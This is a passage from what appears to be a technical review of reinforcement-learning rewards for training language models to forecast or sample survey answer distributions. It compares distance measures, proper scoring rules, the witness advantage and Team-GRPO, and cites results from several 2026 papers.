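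| 0, 0, 1, 0 (everything on C) | 0.400 | 0.604 | 0.767 | 0.750 |

The third and fourth forecasts show why the order of the options matters. The third misplaces 20% of the population by one step, between "not very" and "fairly" worried. The fourth moves 15% by three steps, from "very worried" to "not at all worried". JSD, total variation and squared error rate the fourth forecast as better because it misplaces less probability. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps, so it rates the third as better, at 0.20 against 0.45.

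As before, Wasserstein distance seems the better measure when the options are ordered. But if the question asks which of four parties people would vote for, the options have no natural order. The Wasserstein distance would then depend on the order in which the questionnaire listed the parties, so one of the other three measures is a better choice.

The rewards in the JSD column also cover little of the scale. The running example earns 0.933 even though it puts 70% on an option that 40% of people chose, and an even split, which takes no knowledge of the question, earns 0.960. For small errors, JSD grows roughly with the square of the error. Moving the running example halfway to the survey distribution cuts total variation from 0.30 to 0.15, but JSD from 0.067 to 0.016. The first half of the correction therefore earns about three-quarters of the reward that the full correction would add.

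This difference in scale matters mainly when the reward has other terms, because when the distance is the whole reward, GRPO largely removes the difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for clear layout. Correcting the running example completely is worth 0.30 under total variation but only 0.067 under JSD, so with JSD the model could gain more by improving its layout than by correcting its forecast. Anyone who combines a JSD reward with other terms, as the survey-prediction method Evi-DA does, has to account for JSD's smaller scale when choosing the weights.

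Shares near zero cause a different problem. A model can easily write "A 0%", and if even one respondent chose A, a reward equal to minus the forward KL divergence is minus infinity. The other distances stay finite. For example, with base-2 logarithms, an option the model leaves out adds half its survey share to the JSD.

JSD nevertheless penalizes an error on a small share much more than an equal error on a large one. If 2% of people chose an option and the model writes 0%, that option adds 0.01 to the JSD. If 40% chose it and the model writes 42%, the option adds only about 0.0002. Total variation and squared error treat these two errors alike. JSD therefore suits a designer who cares about small minorities, although sampling error is also proportionally largest for small shares.

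It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. Suh and colleagues found little difference when they replaced a KL loss with a Wasserstein loss in supervised fitting, and the choice may matter just as little in reward training.

### Scoring against a single respondent

So far we have assumed that the trainer knows the survey's shares. Sometimes the data instead record one answer from each person. The same reward formula can be applied by treating each answer as a distribution with 100% on one option, but whether this works depends entirely on the distance the formula uses.

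The relevant idea from statistics is the proper scoring rule. A scoring rule S(q, y) gives a score to a forecast q once the outcome y is known. If outcomes follow the distribution p, the rule is strictly proper when

E[S(p, Y)] > E[S(q, Y)] for every forecast q other than p.

In other words, a forecaster gets the highest average score by writing the true shares, and any other forecast scores less on average.

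The Brier score, which uses squared error, has this property. Take a question with two options and suppose that a share p of the population says Yes. The model writes q for Yes, and the trainer draws one respondent, setting y to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If the reward is 1 − (q − y)², its average over respondents is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. If 70% of respondents say Yes, writing 70% earns 0.79 on average, writing 50% earns 0.75, and writing 100% earns 0.70. Each respondent answers only Yes or No, but over many respondents the reward still leads the model to write 70%. The logarithm of the share written for the respondent's answer is also a strictly proper reward, but it is negative infinity if the model wrote 0% for that answer.

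Total variation fails this test. Against one respondent, one minus the total variation distance is the share that the model assigned to that person's answer. The average reward is therefore linear in q, and writing "Yes 100%" gives an average reward of 0.70, while writing the true 70/30 split gives 0.58. This encourages the same mode collapse as single-answer rewards, with the model writing 100% for the most common answer.

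The Wasserstein reward is also linear in the forecast, and its best forecast puts all the probability on the median option. In a polarised population with 45% at each end of a three-point scale, the model would learn to write 100% for the middle option, which only 10% of people chose. Squaring the gaps between the running totals before adding them fixes this. The result is the ranked probability score, which is strictly proper and still accounts for the order of the options.

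JSD falls in between. Its reward against one respondent depends only on s, the share written for that person's answer:

½[(1 + s) log₂(1 + s) − s log₂ s]

When 70% of people say Yes, a forecast of 70% scores 0.734 on average, a forecast of 100% scores 0.70, and a forecast of 82% scores the maximum, 0.742. So JSD is not a proper scoring rule when the target is a single respondent. The bias gets worse as the majority grows. When 90% say Yes, the best forecast is about 99.8%, which leaves about 0.2% for the 10% who say No.

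For the prices question, the model would learn to write the following under the four rewards if the trainer scored it against one random respondent at a time.

| Distance in the reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wasserstein | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| JSD | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Squared error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

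Pooling respondents before computing the distance reduces the bias. Squared error leads to the true shares with any number of respondents, and the other three approach them as the number grows. The Brier and log scores therefore suit a trainer who has only one answer per profile, while any of the four suits a trainer who has the shares for a large group.

### Proper scores in an experiment

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, used a Brier score to train small models on tasks other than surveys. They wanted users to be able to judge from a model's confidence which answers to trust. The model writes a short rationale, and the researchers then read the probabilities it assigns to the option tokens. Their main method adjusts those probabilities directly by differentiating the Brier score, so the model never writes a percentage and the rationale earns no reward.

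One of their comparisons bears on the argument about total variation. They replaced the Brier score with a linear score, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct option. This is the single-respondent total variation reward on a different scale. In three of four combinations of model and task, the linear score made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in all four it made the model more overconfident. The questions each had one correct answer, so both scores had the same optimum, and the difference arose as training moved toward that optimum.

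Their experiment on ChaosNLI is more like a survey. In this dataset, 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they often disagree. The target is the share of people who gave each judgement, but training used only one randomly drawn person's label at a time. After 800 steps on 1,000 items, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a mean JSD of 0.067 from the true shares on 400 test items, about the same as in the running example. A model trained with the Brier score can evidently learn a distribution from single labels, at least to this accuracy.

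Gao and colleagues then tested whether to reward the rationale with a proper scoring rule too. Starting from the trained models, they ran 400 more steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the rationale using either the Brier score of the probabilities that followed it or a match between one sampled answer and one person's label. In theory the Brier reward should work better, because the match reward favours the most common label.

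| Training | Mean JSD on ChaosNLI |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.0673 |
| First stage continued for 400 steps | 0.0675 |
| Brier reward for the rationale | 0.0649 |
| Sampled-answer reward for the rationale | 0.0628 |

The sampled-answer reward came out slightly ahead of the proper reward, but only in two of three training runs, and the interval that allows for variation between runs included zero. The likely but untested reason is that the model's probabilities hardly changed from one rationale to the next, so neither reward gave much basis for preferring one rationale over another. In both versions, the Brier score also trained the answer probabilities directly, which would have kept the sampled-answer reward from collapsing them. The result is therefore weak evidence against proper rewards for written distributions, where the percentages are themselves sampled text and only the reward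 trains them.

A clearer lesson from ChaosNLI is to score each output separately, not the average of a group. Suppose a population splits evenly on a question, and two outputs are "Yes 100%" and "Yes 0%". Their average is perfect, although each output is as wrong as it can be. Gao and colleagues use an exact identity for the Brier score, in which the score of the average equals the mean of the individual scores plus a term that measures how much the outputs disagree. Rewarding the average therefore gives the model an incentive to produce outputs that disagree with each other.

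With this training, the JSD was worse (higher) by 0.259 for a single output and by 0.115 even for the average of 16 outputs. Correcting for overconfidence after training shrank these gaps to 0.039 and 0.026. The test items were not entirely fresh, since an earlier version of the work had used them, but the effect is large and appeared in all three runs. It should carry over to written survey distributions, where a user normally reads one output rather than an average.

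### A distance reward for written forecasts

In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a distribution that the model writes. Their 4-billion-parameter model forecasts how other people in a negotiation or conversation will react to a proposed action. If a seller offers a price, for instance, the buyer may accept, make a counteroffer or leave. The model lists possible reactions, each with a probability and expected outcomes such as revenue.

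The targets came from simulation. Other language models played out each situation 50 times from the same starting point, and the researchers grouped similar reactions and counted them. The model first learned to imitate the resulting lists. Imitation has a drawback here, because it can penalise a good forecast for using different words or grouping the reactions differently. A second stage therefore used GRPO with this reward:

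0.35 × distribution + 0.20 × coverage + 0.10 × precision + 0.30 × outcomes + 0.05 × variety

The distribution term is one minus the total variation distance between the written probabilities and the simulated frequencies. Coverage is the share of simulated reactions that match something on the list, and precision is the share of written probability on reactions that occurred. The last two terms reward accurate outcome values and penalise near-duplicates. The whole reward is zero if a program can't parse the output. Otherwise, the program rescales the probabilities to add up to one before scoring them, so a forecast that adds up to 120% is not penalised for exceeding 100%.

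| Measure | Imitation | Imitation + GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, negotiation | 0.139 | 0.127 |
| Forecast error, role-play | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Forecast error, scripted scenes | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Customer's payoff in negotiation | 261.3 | 272.8 |
| Rate of critical privacy violations | 0.228 | 0.245 |

GRPO reduced the forecast error in all three environments used for training. Agents that used the forecasts to choose their actions did better on 13 of 15 measures. Privacy violations got worse, and accuracy on information questions stayed the same.

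It is hard to tell how much of this came from the distance reward, because GRPO followed the imitation stage and Pham and colleagues had no comparison model that received the same amount of extra imitation training. The total variation term also made up about a third of the reward, and they didn't test the reward's terms separately. The forecast error in the table is for expected outcomes, not probabilities, and they didn't check whether events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time.

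Replacing the model's probabilities with equal ones made results worse in all five test environments. In negotiation, the customer's payoff fell from 272.8 to 254.6, while in role-play the goal score fell only slightly, from 8.21 to 8.16. The probabilities therefore carry useful information, but this doesn't show that they are accurate. They also describe the reactions of a population of language models.

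The method does carry over to surveys. A program can read probabilities from structured text and score them with total variation, and the model can be trained on that score without a KL penalty. Surveys should even be easier, because every respondent chooses from the same fixed options and nobody has to decide whether two differently worded reactions are the same.

### Does the model answer the way it writes?

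Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the mismatch between written distributions and sampled answers, in models without survey training. They compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which were also trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote answer distributions for the US public and for six groups on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. It also answered the same questions repeatedly in free text as a member of the public, and another language model sorted these answers into the survey's options.

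| Total variation from the survey | Written | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |

An even split over the options scores 0.271. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter model writes the best distributions of the six models, but its own answers are much further from the survey than an even split. All three post-trained models match the survey less closely when they answer it than when they write down a distribution. Agreement between the sorting model and a human expert was only moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66). But the base models' answers were sorted the same way and scored 0.25 to 0.27, so sorting errors probably don't explain the gap.

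The sampled answers also distorted the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Post-trained models exaggerated these differences to about twice their true size, while base models shrank them to about 70%.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and tested each question for 20 demographic groups, which gave 1,680 comparisons. In 77.3% of them, one written distribution was closer to the survey, by Wasserstein distance, than 20 separate answers were. The separate answers were at a disadvantage because a sample of 20 is noisy, but the bigger problem was that they were too alike. Their standard deviation was 0.423 too low on average, while that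 of the written distributions was only 0.042 too high. The survey came out before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include summaries of the results, which would make the shares easier to write down.

Neither study trained a model with rewards, so neither shows how a distance reward would affect this gap. But such a reward scores only text that states percentages, and the model doesn't answer the question as a respondent in any of the rollouts, so its own answers would change only as a side effect.

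This doesn't matter for forecasting a survey. It needn't matter for simulated multiple-choice respondents either, because a random number generator can draw answers from the distribution that the model wrote. It does matter when the simulated respondents have to explain themselves or hold a conversation, or when the aim is for a chat model's own opinions to vary as the public's do. In those cases, the training has to act on the answers themselves.

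## How can sampled answers be rewarded so that their frequencies match a survey?

A model's answers still differ from the distribution it describes, even when the prompt states the exact shares. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for one draw from a 70/30 split between A and B, and it answered A every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

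Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 demographic profiles and had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each person. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, while a single request for the whole distribution gave 0.22. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of profile-question pairs produced the same answer every time, so most of the variety in the pooled answers had to come from differences between the profiles.

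Changing the prompt or the sampling settings helps only a little. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities before sampling, but on some targets GPT-4o would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, and the highest available setting is 2. Across eight versions of the prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average distance from the stated targets was always at least 0.43. On the survey questions, shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls cut the error by 21%.

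Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, as the comparison with base models above suggested. The developers of OLMo 2 released the model at every stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the error at each one. The average distance from stated targets rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training might spread the probabilities out again, but it needs to reward frequency, which can only be measured across many answers.

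### Why a group score teaches nothing

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on the prices question, the model answers B once, C six times and D once. The group's frequencies are (0, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125), and their total variation distance from the survey is 0.35. If all eight rollouts get the same reward of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, every GRPO advantage is zero. The same happens in every other group, so the model learns nothing. When Arabi, Smith and Yadav tried this reward in *Sample What You Say* (2026), the gradient was zero at every step.

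They then tried comparing groups of rollouts. For each prompt, they drew 256 rollouts, split them into four subgroups of 64, and gave every rollout its subgroup's score minus the average of the four scores. The resulting signal is weak because all 64 rollouts in a subgroup share one score, whether each one helped or hurt, and four subgroups from the same model usually have similar scores.

The subgroup score is also biased, because a small sample rarely reproduces a distribution exactly. With 64 draws, a model that samples answers to the prices question exactly in line with the survey's distribution still has an average distance of about 0.08 from the survey. A model can sometimes reduce this sampling noise by dropping rare answers. In an example from Arabi and colleagues, one outcome has a 90% share and 64 rare outcomes divide the other 10%. Over 64 draws, a model that samples perfectly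 has an average distance of 0.106, while a model that always gives the common outcome has a distance of 0.100 and so gets the better reward.

### The witness advantage

Their solution starts from the squared distance, Σ(π(x) − q(x))², where π(x) is the model's share on answer x and q(x) is the target share. (This sum omits the factor of one half used in the earlier table of distances.) If the model gives x slightly more often, the squared distance changes at a rate of 2(π(x) − q(x)). The reward for x should be the negative of that rate, 2(q(x) − π(x)), which is positive for answers the model gives too rarely and negative for answers it gives too often. For the untrained model in the running example, the rewards would be +0.10 for A, +0.20 for B, −0.60 for C and +0.30 for D.

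The trainer can estimate π(x) from the other rollouts in the group, which gives

witness advantage = 2 × (q(x) − share of the other rollouts that answered x).

The name comes from the "witness function" in statistics, which marks where two distributions differ and by how much. The group of eight from above gets these values:

| Answer | Rollouts | Survey share | Share among the other seven | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group mean |
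|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.75 |
| C | 6 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.95 |

GRPO uses the witness advantage as its reward, despite the name, and still subtracts the group mean (here −0.35). The update makes C less likely and B and D more likely. It reinforces D more strongly than B because more respondents chose D. A does not appear in this group, so it receives no reward. The untrained model answers A in 5% of rollouts, so A appears in about a third of groups of eight. When it appears only once, it receives a reward of +0.20.

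Leaving each rollout out of its own count keeps training from pushing a model that already matches the survey towards the most common answer. If each rollout's answer counted towards its own frequency, such a model's average reward in groups of eight would be −0.15 for C and −0.225 for A. With the leave-one-out count, all four average rewards are zero. GAPO, which Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025 to make a model's answers more varied, includes the rollout in its own count and works only for targets that give every option the same share.

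A parser extracts the answer from each rollout, and the formula treats all unreadable output as one extra answer with a target share of zero. In a group of eight with two unreadable rollouts, each of the two gets a reward of −0.29 before GRPO subtracts the mean. A single unreadable rollout gets zero, but on average the reward still discourages unreadable output.

Because the reward depends only on the extracted answer, it would work in the same way if the model reasoned first.

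### Rare answers need more than a sign

Total variation gives a cruder reward. The absolute difference between π(x) and q(x) has the same slope whether the difference is large or small, so the same derivation gives +1 for an answer that is too rare and −1 for one that is too common. This usually works, because a reward that always has the correct sign eventually moves the model close to the target.

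Suppose a sampled answer is rewarded +1 if its frequency among the other rollouts in its group is below its survey share, and −1 if it is above. This reward fails for any answer whose share is below 1/(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts, that threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. If 2% of people chose an option and none of the other seven rollouts gave it, its frequency among them is zero and the reward is +1. If even one of them gave it, the frequency is at least 14% and the reward is −1. An option with a 12% share would get exactly the same rewards, so training would settle on the same share for both options, unless it dropped one of them entirely.

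The witness advantage avoids this because its size depends on the target. A lone rollout that chooses the 2% option gets an advantage of +0.04, while one that chooses the 12% option gets +0.24.

Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, which makes the threshold only 1.6%, so the sign would be good enough for most survey questions. On the Zipf training targets, which have a long tail of rare outcomes, the median total variation distance ended at 0.60 with the sign and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training targets, the two were nearly tied, at 0.151 and 0.132.

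### Teaching a model to draw from a stated distribution

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 600 steps, which took about an hour on one GPU. Each prompt described a distribution and asked for one draw. One prompt described a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005 and asked the model to flip it once. Training lowered the model's probability of answering heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the stated probability.

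The training set had 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson counts. The tests covered new parameters for those families and 100 distributions from five new families, such as the highest roll among several dice. The comparison method, supervised cross-entropy training, fits the model directly to the stated probabilities and has the same gradient as the forward KL loss. The table gives the error as excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits.

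| | Training distributions | New parameters | New families | MMLU (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

(The first two columns of errors leave out Zipf distributions.)

Direct fitting with cross-entropy was more accurate on the families the model had trained on, and the witness advantage was slightly more accurate on new ones. The methods differed more in their effect on general ability. Cross-entropy training lowered the MMLU score by 10 points and the IFEval score by 23, while the witness advantage barely lowered either.

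This comparison isn't quite fair to direct fitting, as the paper acknowledges. The reward runs had a KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point, while the cross-entropy run had no such penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues also didn't tune the cross-entropy run to preserve general ability. They note that Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used a similar loss and reported little change on a general benchmark, but trained only a small set of added weights for at most 50 steps. More careful direct fitting might well keep its accuracy without damaging general ability, so the result isn't a strong reason to prefer rewards.

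Nearly two-thirds of the error on new families remained after training, and one family, which counts how many boxes stay empty, didn't improve at all. In a side experiment, training on a single geometric distribution reduced the error on new families by 33%, about as much as training on 240 distributions from fifteen families. But that model largely ignored the parameters in the prompt. Part of the improvement on new families can therefore come from a better default spread of answers, even if the model doesn't follow the stated distribution more closely.

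Encouraging variety for its own sake didn't work either. The entropy-bonus baseline ended with an error of 0.663 on the training distributions, worse than the untrained model's 0.477.

### Opinion distributions in the prompt

A second set of experiments used survey data. Each prompt gave a GlobalOpinionQA question, a country, the options and the share of the country's respondents who chose each option, and asked for one answer. The training set also had prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A task about book preferences in different demographic groups appeared only in testing.

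| Excess total variation | Qwen 1.5B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Qwen 1.5B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, new questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and GlobalOpinionQA, shares removed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On new survey questions, the frequencies of the trained model's sampled answers matched the survey almost perfectly. Training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points this time, more than measurement noise would explain.

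This shows that the model learned to sample, but it is little evidence of how well the model can estimate public opinion, because the prompt gives the distribution. Sampling may be enough for simulating respondents. Someone who already has a good estimate of a group's opinions, from a survey or another model, can put it in the prompt and get answers with roughly the right frequencies.

For the last row of the table, Arabi and colleagues removed the shares from the prompt, and the error still fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This drop may not reflect knowledge of public opinion, because half of those prompts describe an urn, and a model can work out the right shares from the balls in it. The paper reports only one error figure for the urn and survey prompts combined, so the improvement on the survey questions could be much smaller.

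On these tasks, Arabi and colleagues stopped the group-score run at step 77 of 600 because fewer than half of the model's outputs were still valid answers.

### What subtracting the group mean does

The earlier argument that subtracting the group mean is harmless assumes that a rollout's answer doesn't affect the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. Frequency rewards violate this assumption because each additional rollout that answers C lowers the reward for every other rollout that answers C.

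Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequences. For each possible answer y, they define its own value as the average reward of a rollout that gives y, and its externality as the average total reward of the rest of the group when one rollout gives y. On average, the update acts as if the reward for y were

own value + α × externality.

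Raising the group's average reward requires an α of 1, so that each rollout gets credit for its whole effect on the group. If the trainer subtracts nothing or a constant from each reward, α is 0. With GRPO, α is −1/(G − 1). It is negative because each rollout is scored against the group mean and so gains when the others' rewards fall, which is the tournament that the paper's title refers to.

The reward for matching a survey is 2t(y) − c, where t(y) is the survey share of the rollout's answer and c, the collision rate, is the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. Averaged over the group, its expected value is Σt² − Σ(π − t)², where π is the model's probability of each answer. On the prices question, this is 0.30 minus the squared distance from the survey. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model matches the survey exactly.

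The own value of y is 2t(y) − π(y), because another rollout gives the same answer with probability π(y). The externality is −π(y), apart from a constant, because each matching rollout elsewhere in the group also loses reward. With α = 1, the total is 2t(y) − 2π(y), which is zero for every answer when the model matches the survey. With GRPO it is

2t(y) − π(y) × (G − 2)/(G − 1),

so the term that should stop the model from repeating itself has less than half its proper weight.

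With two rollouts, that term disappears. If both answer C, each gets 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, so both advantages are zero. If one answers C and the other D, there is no collision, so the rewards are 0.80 and 0.60 and the advantages are +0.10 and −0.10. Training therefore makes C more likely whenever the two answers differ, and nothing discourages the model from answering C twice. The model ends up always answering C, as it did with the simple survey-share reward.

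Larger groups help, but they don't solve the problem. Training stops changing the model when all the answers it still gives have the same value in the formula above and the answers it has dropped have a lower value. With four rollouts, this happens at about (0, 0.03, 0.63, 0.33), where B, C and D each have a value of 0.38 and A has a value of 0.20. The total variation distance from the survey is 0.27, barely better than the untrained model's 0.30. With eight rollouts, training ends at (0, 0.10, 0.57, 0.33), and even with an unlimited group it would end at (0, 0.13, 0.53, 0.33). At any group size, the model stops giving answer A, "not at all worried" about prices.

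### Why the witness advantage mostly escapes

A factor of two explains the apparent disagreement between the two papers. Arabi and colleagues got close to the target using GRPO with a frequency reward, while Gao, Shi and colleagues proved that GRPO with a frequency reward never reaches it. The witness advantage doubles the collision rate c, giving 2t(y) − 2c. Its own value is therefore 2t(y) − 2π(y), which already includes the reduction in the other rollouts' rewards.

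Subtracting the group mean still adds a small pull towards common answers, but its weight is only 1/G. Arabi and colleagues derived this bias themselves and showed that it moves the end point by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance. The end points for the prices question are:

| Rollouts per group | Reward 2t − c | Witness advantage, 2t − 2c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
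| 4 | 0, 0.033, 0.633, 0.333 | 0.025, 0.175, 0.475, 0.325 |
| 8 | 0, 0.100, 0.567, 0.333 | 0.075, 0.192, 0.425, 0.308 |
| 64 | 0, 0.130, 0.537, 0.333 | 0.098, 0.199, 0.402, 0.301 |

The bias is far too small to notice in the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used. With four rollouts, it would make the model give A only a quarter as often as respondents did. With two rollouts, the collision rate cancels whether or not it is doubled, and the model ends up answering C under either reward.

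The trainer can remove the bias in any group of three or more rollouts by multiplying the collision rate by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), where G is the number of rollouts in the group. This factor is 3 for four rollouts, about 2.33 for eight and 2.03 for 64, so doubling the collision rate falls noticeably short only in small groups.

### Team-GRPO

Gao, Shi and colleagues propose a more general correction, called Team-GRPO, which gives each rollout credit for how much it improves the group:

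advantage = G × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this rollout).

The second mean uses rewards recomputed without the rollout, so it doesn't depend on that rollout's answer and can't bias the update. In the earlier group of eight (one B, six C and one D), the mean of the 2t − c rewards is 0.189. Removing the D lowers the mean to 0.029, so D gets an advantage of 8 × 0.161, or about +1.29. Removing one C raises it to 0.238, so each C gets −0.39. B gets +1.06.

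With two rollouts, removing one leaves a single answer, which can't collide with another. Team-GRPO then gives each rollout the pair's total reward, minus an estimate of that total made without the rollout's own answer. Two Cs total −0.40, while a C and a D total 1.40, so training now favors varied answers.

The correction needs no extra calls to the model, only some arithmetic on rewards that the trainer already has. Its updates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of those from ordinary group comparison in most of the cases the paper computes for groups of four or more. For the survey reward, the correction has the same effect as the larger multiplier on the collision rate. The general form is more useful when a reward also depends on the quality of each answer, because a new multiplier may not be enough.

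### The test on new survey questions

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested these methods on GlobalOpinionQA with Qwen3.5-9B. They prompted the model to imagine being a randomly selected adult in a given country and to reply with one option letter. Unlike the prompts in *Sample What You Say*, theirs didn't state the country's answer shares, so the model had to learn them from the rewards and apply what it learned to new questions. The training set had 32,372 question-country pairs and the test set had 1,154, with no question in both. Every method used 256 rollouts per step for 200 steps.

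The measure is the squared distance, Σ(π − t)². On the prices question, it would be 0.125 for the untrained model in the running example and 0.50 for a model that always answers C.

| Squared error on new questions | 2 rollouts | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward 2t − c | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO, witness advantage | same as above | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

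The untrained model's error was 0.197, and GRPO with two rollouts made it two and a half times worse. On 97% of test items, the GRPO-trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Team-GRPO, with the same reward and number of rollouts, cut the error to 0.081. Training without subtracting a group mean gave an error of 0.131, lower than GRPO's at any group size.

The results for the witness advantage also matched the theory. With four rollouts it did clearly worse than Team-GRPO, and with eight the two differed by no more than repeated runs did. The formula for the end points was accurate across the whole experiment. Over 13 settings, the predicted and measured shares of the model's most common answer had a correlation of 0.995. The measured shares were about 0.05 lower than predicted on average, perhaps because training hadn't quite finished. Gao, Shi and colleagues made the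 main predictions before running the tests, which makes the agreement more convincing.

Both papers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the size of the advantage carries information here. Restoring the division didn't fix ordinary GRPO, whose error was 0.508 with two rollouts and 0.207 with four.

The case for the correction is strong, but how well the trained model represents each country is less clear. The total variation distance was still between 0.23 and 0.24 after Team-GRPO, compared with 0.33 before training. Some of the remaining distance is probably sampling noise, since each test item had only 32 sampled answers. With that many, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.12 on the prices question. But the paper doesn't compare the model with an even split across the answers, which would have a squared error of just 0.05 on the prices question. An even split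 would do much worse on questions with a large majority, so the model might or might not beat it overall. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning about countries and how much from no longer giving one answer every time.

There is also no comparison with direct fitting, which would have been easy to run because the model replies with a single letter. Rewards should have the advantage when the model reasons before answering, but neither paper tested this, as they capped survey answers at 16 and 24 tokens.

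A test on open-ended requests suggests that the tournament effect isn't limited to multiple choice. The reward was a quality score, increased when a response differed from the others in its group. With two rollouts, ordinary GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten responses from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 seven times out of ten, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

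### Other frequency rewards

The log-ratio reward from the entropy discussion, log t(y) − log π(y), also depends on the group when the trainer estimates π from the rollouts. In large groups, the tournament effect nearly cancels, because each rollout that answers y slightly lowers the reward of every other rollout with that answer, by an amount inversely proportional to how many there are. The total loss is about the same for common and rare answers, so it acts as a constant and barely changes the update. Unlike the witness advantage, the log-ratio reward works poorly in small groups, because the estimate of π is noisy and the reward becomes infinite when no other rollout gives the same answer.

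Two other papers also reward sampled answers for matching a distribution. The GRPO baseline in *ACE-Align* (2026) compares sampled responses with the survey's distribution. *MaD-RL* (2026) fits any target distribution over a set of categories, including an uneven one, while also optimising a separate task reward. The trained model's answer frequencies then depend on the balance between the two rewards, so even an unbiased method would match the survey exactly only if every option earned the same task reward.

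## How can a reward preserve differences between groups?

A model can match a whole population's distribution of answers and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose a country consists of two equal-sized groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour a policy, so national support is 50%. A model that answers Yes half the time for members of either group matches the national figure but is 30 percentage points off for both groups. It would still receive the maximum reward if the reward were computed from the national distribution.

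A reward can preserve differences between groups by scoring the model within each group. The model outputs Yes too rarely for the first group and too often for the second, so this reward would increase the difference between the two groups' answers. This is easy with two groups but gets harder when the survey records a dozen things about each person.

### Why not use every combination of attributes?

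*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* describes the respondents in OpinionQA by twelve attributes, including age, party, religion and income. These attributes have 55 categories in total, which makes about 37 million possible combinations. The training data have roughly 970 respondents per question, so almost every combination is empty and most of the others contain one person. A target taken from one person puts 100% on one option, so the reward would again be the exact-match reward, which favours the most common answer.

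The paper's method, DVR, uses groups that share a single attribute, such as Republicans, Midwesterners or people over 65, plus one group for everybody. Each person can belong to thirteen of these groups. DVR uses a group for a question only if at least 50 of its members in the training data answered and no more than half refused. This leaves 9,040 question-group pairs.

Groups defined by a single attribute can still hide differences between their subgroups. If 80% of young men and old women favour a policy, but only 20% of young women and old men do, then support is 50% among men, women, the young and the old (assuming the four subgroups are equally large). A model that answers Yes half the time for everybody matches all four of these broader groups.

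### How the reward works

Each prompt lists a respondent's attributes, asks one question and tells the model to reason and then answer as that person. The model produces eight rollouts. For every question and group, the trainer keeps a running estimate of how often the model gives each answer. When a Midwestern Republican comes up, the eight answers update the estimates for Midwesterners, for Republicans and for all the person's other groups:

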